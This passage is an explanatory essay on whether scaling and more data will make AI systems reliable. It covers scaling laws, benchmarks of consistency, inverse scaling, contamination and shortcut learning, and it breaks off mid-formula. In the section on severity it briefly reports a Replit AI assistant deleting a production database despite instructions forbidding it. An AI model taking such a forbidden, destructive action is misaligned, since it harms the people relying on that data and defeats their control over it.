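# Will scaling and more data make AI systems reliable?

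## What reliability means and what counts as scaling

The reliability of an AI system is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, and how bad its failures are. Researchers distinguish it from capability, which is what the system can do at its best or on average. The distinction matters most for large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and that companies now sell for programming, research and general assistance. These systems solve problems that specialists cannot, but they also invent court cases, miscount objects in pictures and answer the same question differently on different days. Some researchers attribute these failures to the systems' design, while others expect them to diminish as developers train larger models on more data, a practice called scaling.

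AI had achieved a great deal by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cite an AI-assisted, formally verified advance on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid mechanics and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. They also tested 18 recent models on tasks that take most people about a minute. One task was to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. Models from several companies failed to give the correct answer, four.

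The test has 136 families of four prompts. Each family has one original question and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture without making the task harder. The Google team drew six answers per prompt from each model and estimated how often the model would get all four prompts right four times each, sixteen correct answers in all. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but were estimated to get all sixteen answers right on only 80.5 to 92.4 percent of families.

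Those scores don't describe performance on everyday questions, because the team kept only tasks on which at least one earlier model had failed. People working with pen and paper answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. More oddly, in the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on arithmetic and logic and best on pictures, while the order was reversed for the models.

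Hallucinations, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact, have reached the courts. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public legal tracker had identified 1,598 US cases involving citations that AI had fabricated, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The count is not an error rate, because it grows with the number of lawyers who use the tools.

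Chatbots can also be inconsistent in ordinary use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly failed to answer consistently.

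The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this profile of abilities "jagged". It reported in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture, work out how things are arranged in space, and recover from a simple mistake partway through a long task. The first two problems remained in November. In Kelly and colleagues' results, misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image caused 31 percent of wrong answers, and miscounted objects caused another 23 percent.

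### Capability and reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, where an average success rate has never been enough to certify a machine. It splits reliability into four properties.

Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time it is run under identical conditions. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) ran each of 161 tasks on scientific images three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra were about equally capable by one measure, each solving around three-quarters of the tasks at least once. But GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, solving 63 percent of the tasks all three times, compared with 45 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

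Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A customer who types "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who types "cancel my subscription", and a robust system treats them alike. A robust system also handles faults in its surroundings, such as a database that times out. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in a family of four spatial puzzles. That variant produced 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together produced 11. Reviewers had checked that all four posed the same kind of problem.

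Predictability is whether a user can tell in advance when the system is likely to fail. It depends largely on calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model reports 80 percent confidence on a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. The chatbots that gave Full Fact outdated information as though it were current failed on predictability as well as accuracy, because a user would see no sign in such an answer that it needed checking.

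Severity is how bad the consequences of a failure are. Rabanser and colleagues call this "safety", in a deliberately narrow sense, and cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A success rate does not measure severity, because deleting a database and misplacing a comma each count as one failure.

They argue that all four are independent of raw capability. That is right as a matter of definition, but it also means that a system that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent. The best model in the Google test, GPT-6.2 Astra, comes close to this on the prompts it misses. It answered 97.8 percent of prompts correctly on one try, and its chance of at least one success in four tries was 97.9 percent, so it repeated nearly all of its errors when it tried again.

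Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying capability, since in nearly every family at least one of the sixteen attempts succeeds. That standard is generous, because a single success on a single variant meets it. They also find that, averaged across models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half comes from answers that change from run to run. A low score on a test of repeated success, such as the sixteen-answer score, can therefore mean that a system is inconsistent, or that it is consistent but lacks some ability, and the remedies for the two may differ.

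Averages can also mislead because a model with a high average score can still fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index.

### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To produce a reply, the software usually picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Because of this randomness, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

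Training sets the parameters. They start out random, and the probabilities are worthless. The training program takes a stretch of real text, looks up the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty, the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in that direction. The step size is called the learning rate, and developers usually shrink it during a run.

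Pretraining is this procedure repeated over billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of programming, because these help it predict text. The loss measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, not whether what they wrote is true, so a true statement scores well only to the extent that people tend to write it.

A pretrained model continues text and is not yet a good assistant. Developers shape how it answers through post-training, which uses examples of good replies, human judgements about which of two replies is better, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. For some tasks, the scoring can be done by a verifier, which is a program that, for example, checks a sum or runs code against tests.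 A verifier can grade far more attempts than people could.

This kind of post-training produces reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Users can get more steps by allowing more computation per answer. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and this extra computation, though larger pretraining runs still help.

### The scaling law of 2022

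People who expect size to fix models' failures rely on a pattern that researchers first measured in pretraining. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as its parameters increase. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. Kaplan's group also calculated that developers with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. For two years developers largely followed that advice, building larger and larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

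Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and that Kaplan's group had been wrong to advise putting extra computation mainly into size. Kaplan's group had used one learning-rate schedule for all its runs, whatever their length, and measured the loss partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule has not yet taken the small final steps that lower its loss, so it looks worse than a model whose schedule ends at that point. Short training runs on less data therefore seemed less effective than they were, which contributed to the group's advice. Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 models and matched each schedule to the length of its run.

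They summarised the results in a formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable even to that predictor. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these penalties, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published fit gives $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

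Putting numbers into the law shows what it predicts. Hoffmann's group at DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test their conclusion, using about as much computation as the company had used for Gopher, an earlier model. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 | 1.993 |
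| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 1.752 |

In Gopher's row, the data term is nearly five times the size term, so more parameters could hardly have lowered its loss. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, beat it on a large range of tests. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would have almost exactly half the reducible loss, 0.124 instead of 0.247, but the same $E$. Since training computation is roughly $6ND$, that halving requires a hundred times as much computation, and the next requires another hundredfold increase.

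$E$ reflects how unpredictable text is, and it doesn't set a minimum on a model's mistakes. After the words "my sister's name is", even the best predictor can only assign probabilities to many names, and the resulting loss is not an error about the world. A model that reached $E$ could in principle state no falsehoods when asked questions, or many, depending on what people write and on how developers turn the predictor into an assistant.

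$L$ is an average over all tokens and can improve while some parts get worse, so we can't infer from its smooth fall that each particular failure will become less common. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in most of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test, but lower in four, including college mathematics (32 percent against 37) and formal logic (33.3 against 35.7).

The law is now a piece of history, though an influential one. Its constants were never quite settled. Hoffmann's group estimated the best allocation in three ways, and for a model of 67 billion parameters one method recommends 1.7 trillion tokens while the formula above recommends 4.1 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the familiar rule of about 20 tokens per parameter to the case where the two exponents are nearly equal. At the best split of a fixed budget, $\alpha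 A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. If $\alpha = \beta$, this reduces to

$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

which is the same at every budget. With exponents of 0.35 and $B$ about 2.85 times $A$, the ratio comes out at 20. The revision barely touches the worked example: with both exponents at 0.35, ten times more of everything cuts the reducible loss by 55 percent where the original constants give 50.

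Developers' practice has changed more than the law's constants have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers also pay each time someone uses the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model on more tokens than the rule advises. The law also covers only pretraining, with no term for reinforcement learning or for the computation a reasoning model uses to produce an answer.

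### Narrow and broad scaling

That omission is why people who argue about scaling often misunderstand each other. In the narrow sense, which the 2022 formula describes, scaling means more parameters, data and computing power with the training method unchanged. In the broad sense, it also includes more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

Scaling is hard to separate from other improvements even in the textbook case. Chinchilla used about the same computation as Gopher, so its advantage came from using that computation better. Hoffmann's group also switched to a different optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model's parameters at each training step, and found in smaller experiments that it worked better than the old one.

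What a result shows about scaling can depend on which sense of the word is used. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at low and at high reasoning effort, which raised its intermediate work from an average of 29 tokens per question to 6,616. The share of families with all sixteen answers right rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision tasks. In the broad sense, scaling nearly eliminated unreliability on the mathematical and symbolic tasks and barely reduced it on the vision tasks. The experiment did not test scaling in the narrow sense, because both runs used the same model. The effect also varies a good deal between models. Gemini 4 Neon, a sibling model, did no better at its highest setting than at low effort.

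### Three claims that critics run together

Critics who argue that scaling "won't fix" a failure may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the failure will never disappear, however large $N$ and $D$ become, because the error rate approaches some floor above zero. Testing actual models cannot establish this, because each model is finite and the next might do better. It requires a proof, which has to specify the systems and errors it covers.

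Or they may mean that the failure will shrink too slowly to matter. Measurement can settle this claim, which depends on how fast the failure rate falls, what the improvement costs and how much is at stake. Suppose, for illustration only, that a model's rate of wrong answers fell in proportion to the reducible loss, halving with every hundredfold increase in computation. Getting from 2 wrong answers in 100 to 2 in 10,000 would then take between six and seven halvings, or about 20 trillion times the computation, which nobody could pay for.

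But the 2022 formula doesn't imply that failures follow this curve, and some have fallen faster. In the Google test, Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers on 12.2 percent of attempts, and the next version, Fable 5.2, on just under 6 percent. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from size rather than changes in training. Whether progress is too slow also depends on the job, since an error rate that is acceptable in a draft an editor will read may be unacceptable in a system that moves money unattended.

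The remaining possibility is that only a change in design will remove the failure. Someone who believes this can still be quite optimistic, expecting a better vision component or a new training objective to fix it within a year. The clean test is to enlarge a model while holding its recipe fixed, and separately to change the recipe while holding size fixed. Commercial releases seldom allow this because a new version may change both at once. The claim also depends on what the critic means by scaling. If reinforcement learning against a verifier removes a failure, that refutes the claim that no amount of extra training would help, but it can also be counted as support for the narrower claim that predicting more text would not help.

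## The case that scale and data will remove the failures

People who expect scale to fix AI's failures usually argue from history. The classic statement is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and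 shapes. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and then stopped helping, and a method that could use more computation overtook it.

Sutton's lesson applies directly to failures like miscounted coffee mugs. He lists notions of objects and space among the things researchers should not build into a system, though an engineer who sees such a failure may be tempted to add them. He wants researchers to build methods that can discover these notions instead.

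But Sutton's cases are about which research programmes won, and none of them measures how often the winner made elementary mistakes. He also doesn't say that design is irrelevant. Vision networks kept convolution, a human invention that applies the same small filter across the whole picture. Sutton's argument favours general methods over hand-built ones, but it doesn't show that today's general method is the right one, and he has since become a critic of language models.

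### The scaling hypothesis

The writer Gwern Branwen applied the idea to language models after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took this as evidence for the strong claim that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". He attributed a weaker view to DeepMind, that researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence before they can scale it up.

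Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says his version of the scaling hypothesis dates from 2017. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he listed seven things that matter: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two concerning numerical stability. He thinks clever techniques matter little beyond these. His hypothesis concerns scaling in the broad sense, because somebody has to choose the data and the objective, and he counts reinforcement learning among the objectives that scale.

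OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, similarly argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data.

These are mainly claims about capability. Gwern comes closest to a claim about reliability when he writes that the problems of simple neural networks "vanish" at sufficient scale. The full argument that scale will remove the failures runs roughly like this:

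1. To predict text better, a model has to learn ever finer regularities in it.
2. What looks like a missing faculty, such as a sense of cause and effect, is a regularity that the model has not yet learned well.
3. Prediction error falls predictably as models, data and computing power grow.
4. So a large enough model will learn the missing regularity, and the failure will go.

### From prediction to understanding

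Gwern describes what a model learns as its error falls, measured in bits per character. A program that guesses characters at random has an error of 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2, a passage sounds human for a few sentences before it makes a mistake such as describing a dead person as alive.

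People manage about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong, including whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer. He writes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction," because closing the gap completely would require whatever knowledge people use to avoid those mistakes.

Gwern also has an explanation for why small models seem to lack faculties. He says neural networks are "lazy" and first learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. A network can memorise many sums in less space than it would need for a procedure that adds. But it can't memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough varied examples the procedure takes less space than memorising the answers. He points to a similar change in video-game experiments. Systems trained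 on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while systems trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

This mechanism is plausible, but the incentive to fix any particular failure can be tiny. Gwern estimates that a model that always gets gendered pronouns right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Rarer errors affect the loss much less. Suppose one token in a million depends on some piece of spatial reasoning, and a model goes from giving the right token a probability of 0.5 to giving it 0.99. Its loss on that token falls by 0.68, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000007. That is about three millionths of the reducible loss that the 2022 formula assigns to Chinchilla, which is too little to see on the overall loss curve.

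The natural reply is that tasks share regularities, so a model doesn't need a million examples of a rare spatial puzzle if ordinary text and pictures teach the same underlying skill. That seems right for arithmetic, where one procedure works for every sum. Whether it holds for a given failure has to be tested, and this is the argument's weakest point. The second step also has a gap that more data can't close, because sometimes the training data predicts the wrong answer, and a better predictor will then be more likely to give it.

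Gwern was not convinced by the theory until he saw the results from GPT-3. He wrote that it felt "too much like a magic trick", that it might need more text than exists, and that current architectures might level off at poor performance.

### Prediction error since 2022

For much of 2025 it looked as if the third step had failed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, published in February, presented a very large model as the next advance in pretraining. Glenn Lockwood, a specialist in high-performance computing, judged the results uninteresting for the cost and, in *GPT-4.5*, called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". In November Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scale, said that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expected another hundredfold increase in scale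 to make a difference but not to transform what AI could do.

The figures that Pachocki published a year later show that pretraining was still improving models. They give the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's private codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

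Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began to produce one new result after another on open mathematical problems. Because loss is a logarithm, we can convert these figures to the typical probability a model gave the actual next token, which rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. This modest-looking gain in prediction accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

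The figures don't show that size caused the gain. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see it plotted against training computation, as a test of a scaling law requires. Better data could explain a good part of the fall in loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of typical public training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would, and the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their training runs were about 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, so the ratio may be different for leading models. But much of the gain from newer data came from wider collection and better filtering of text, which is not scaling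 in the narrow sense.

Even a perfectly predictable loss doesn't show when a given failure will end. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an early attempt to link loss to failures, fitted accuracy on standard tests to a model's loss and extended the trend, which forecasts only the average score on a test. Gwern wrote in his own essay that he didn't know what a further drop in loss would bring, and that as far as he could tell, nobody else did either. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same complaint in a 2026 comment, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor on loss among the measure's difficulties.

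In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in "general cognitive capabilities" and have over a decade of evidence behind them. This goes further than the 2022 law, which predicts loss rather than abilities. Experience suggests that lower loss generally brings greater abilities, but it gives little guidance about individual failures.

### Failures once called permanent

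That experience includes several failures that critics considered fundamental but that later models no longer showed. The best known involve Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. Levesque hoped that programs would need knowledge of the world to get both right, because counting which words occur together would not help. In a 2016 competition, the best program scored 58 percent.

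*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's early advocates, reports that by 2019 several language models with extra training on such problems had passed 90 percent. Researchers had meanwhile built a larger and harder collection, WinoGrande, on which people score 94 percent. GPT-3 reached 77.7 percent, and Gwern guessed in 2020 that models of about 10 trillion parameters would solve the test. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent in 2023. Scores had risen as Gwern expected, but his parameter estimate can't be checked against this result because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size.

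In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out, in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, that newer models handled many of the prompts that older ones had failed, and he expected the pattern to continue. The psychologist Gary Marcus had been collecting everyday questions that GPT-2 and then GPT-3 got wrong. In January 2020 he asked GPT-2 what you start when you drop matches on kindling and logs in a fireplace, and it failed to answer "a fire". Later that year Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker was dead.

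The improvement has continued, but it has several possible causes. The version of GPT-3 available in 2022 had also been post-trained on human-written answers, and Marcus's prompts had been public for two years. Nobody can say how much each contributed.

Larger models do worse on some tasks, which is a harder problem for the argument. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes 11 such tasks, which Ian McKenzie and colleagues found through a public contest. In one, a model must finish a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word. Larger models were more likely to write the usual ending instead, because they had learned the proverb better. In another, the model must redefine π as 462 and give its first digit. Larger models more often answered 3. Models fail such tasks because they have learned a pattern too well, which is the opposite of what the argument assumes.

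Yet several of these trends reversed too. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues ran all 11 tasks on models trained with about five times more computation than the contest had used. They reported that performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on one of the contest's tasks, in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth making regardless of how it turned out. A plausible explanation is that medium-sized models are capable enough to detect the distracting pattern, but only larger ones can disregard it. That favours scale in the long run, but a developer who makes a model somewhat larger may make some failures worse.

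How often a model invents facts is a more direct test of reliability. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for models, GPT-4.5 gave false answers 37.1 percent of the time. Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, compares that with 61.8 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for the reasoning model o1 and 80.3 percent for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Lockwood thought GPT-4.5 had put an end to the scaling laws, but although it still answered more than a third of the questions falsely, it hallucinated far less than its predecessor, as the scaling laws would lead one to hope.

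The record is lopsided because people describe failures that ended more often than those that didn't. Miscounted objects and fabricated citations were familiar problems years ago and persisted in 2026. Still, the overturned predictions show that a critic can't infer from one model's failure, however basic it looks, that the whole approach is incapable of overcoming it.

### The ARC-AGI tests

AI systems went from failure to success fastest on tests designed so that stored knowledge would not be enough. In AI researcher François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2*, a May 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on the second version of the test. OpenAI reported 52.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December, and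 GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 percent in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive worlds that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent on the standard test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz gives these figures in two reviews from that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

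A sceptical essay from the GPT-3 period, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, forecast that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities and that little would come of it. This was a poor forecast of AI progress overall, but a better one of what pretraining alone would achieve. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the rise from 3 to 52.9 percent owed little to better prediction of text. The model was the same for both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap of almost 30 points between them comes from the setup around it.

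These scores also measure capability. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the same GPT-6.2 Astra still got a small set of simple questions wrong on nearly every try.

### Leaked questions and training targets

Critics have reason to discount any such record, because models train on much of the internet, including published test questions. A model that has seen a question, or a close copy, may recall the answer without being able to work it out. Researchers call this contamination. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* gives it as the reason OpenAI switched from public tests to testing on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data.

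Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions, by using many similar ones. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's loss figures, which are measured on code, might exaggerate recent models' progress because those models train more heavily on code. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models with public weights. He measured their base models' loss on web pages, code and other text, all newer than the models' training data. The measures agreed closely, and his results barely depended on which he used. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI's models may differ.

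Contamination can't explain everything. No model could have recalled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed until Anthropic's mathematicians and Claude produced one. According to Huxiu, the proof runs to about 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a system can fail any number of times as long as a verifier eventually accepts one attempt. A user who asks a chatbot a single question has no verifier to filter out wrong answers.

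A narrower form of the objection still applies to reliability. When a model stops getting a well-known question wrong, it may have learned the general skill or only the answer. We can check which by asking new questions of the same kind or rewording the original. This is why the spatial puzzle in Kelly and colleagues' test, where one variant caused trouble, is awkward for people who expect scale to remove the failures.

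### Gains from reinforcement learning

Another objection accepts the gains but disputes their source. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise stresses that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out the stage that follows. Ivanov found that among his 19 open models, scores on Epoch's capabilities index at a fixed loss still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models were improving overall.

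This is strong evidence against the narrow form of the argument, in which lower prediction error alone removes the failures. Someone who holds the broad form can accept every figure. Raschka, for example, thinks that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and that post-training lets the model use it. Amodei told Patel that "we're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training", and said that scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He expects broad RL training to generalise as broad pretraining did, where GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, and GPT-2 did better after training on a wide range of web pages.

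Patel objected that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Without one, the claim in the argument's third step that failures will diminish predictably is an extrapolation from a few published curves. The broad form is also harder to refute, because if any new training method counts as more scaling, a setback for an old method is not evidence against it. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the public's changing moods. Lockwood replies that this reinterprets the scaling laws as jagged in detail but smooth overall, much as the chip industry reinterpreted Moore's law so that it would still hold.

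Amodei qualifies his claim. He gave 90 percent odds that within ten years AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He already sees skills transfer from verifiable tasks to these, but accepts that the transfer might be incomplete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, which a larger training run does not settle. Many everyday failures also involve work that is hard to verify, since a verifier can't easily tell whether a fluent summary has left out the most important fact.

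## Failures traced to the learning method

Many critics trace unreliability to what training optimises. The loss falls whenever a model predicts its training examples better, whether its rule reflects how the world works or merely fits those examples. A rule that merely fits is likely to fail under distribution shift, when the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was trained on. Gwern expects larger models to stop relying on such rules. The critics reply that a larger model trained the same way may instead exploit them better.

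### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the team moved the stars and moons around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape.

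At least three rules would have solved the original task: going by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three score equally well on pictures from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training examples and on fresh examples of the same kind, but fails on examples that differ systematically. An ordinary test uses fresh examples of the same kind, so it exposes overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples, but does not expose a shortcut.

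Real systems take shortcuts too. Image classifiers that had mostly seen cows on grass failed to recognise a cow on a beach. A system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was there to make reasonable guesses.

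Geirhos and colleagues argue that enlarging a dataset, even by orders of magnitude, doesn't remove these opportunities for shortcuts, because cows in a huge collection of photographs still mostly stand on grass. They also point out that a network's design can block a particular shortcut. For example, a convolutional network could not have sorted stars from moons by location, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

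### A worked example

Suppose a system has to learn a yes-or-no label, and half the labels are yes. One feature, the true cause, agrees with the label in 90 percent of training cases. Another, the shortcut, agrees in 95 percent. If the system can use only one feature, it will learn the shortcut, because that halves its errors. If it is then used where the shortcut matches the label only by chance, its accuracy will fall to 50 percent, while the true cause would still have given 90 percent.

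More data from the same source doesn't correct the error, and it makes the learner less likely to avoid it by chance. If the two features err independently, a learner with 100 examples will pick the true cause by accident about 9 percent of the time. With 1,000 examples, that happens about once in 100,000 attempts.

A learner that can use both features does no better. When the features predict different answers, the shortcut is right 68 percent of the time, so following it is still the most accurate policy.

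What helps is data that breaks the link. If a fraction $q$ of the training cases come from a source where the shortcut is useless, its overall accuracy is

$$0.95(1-q) + 0.5q = 0.95 - 0.45q$$

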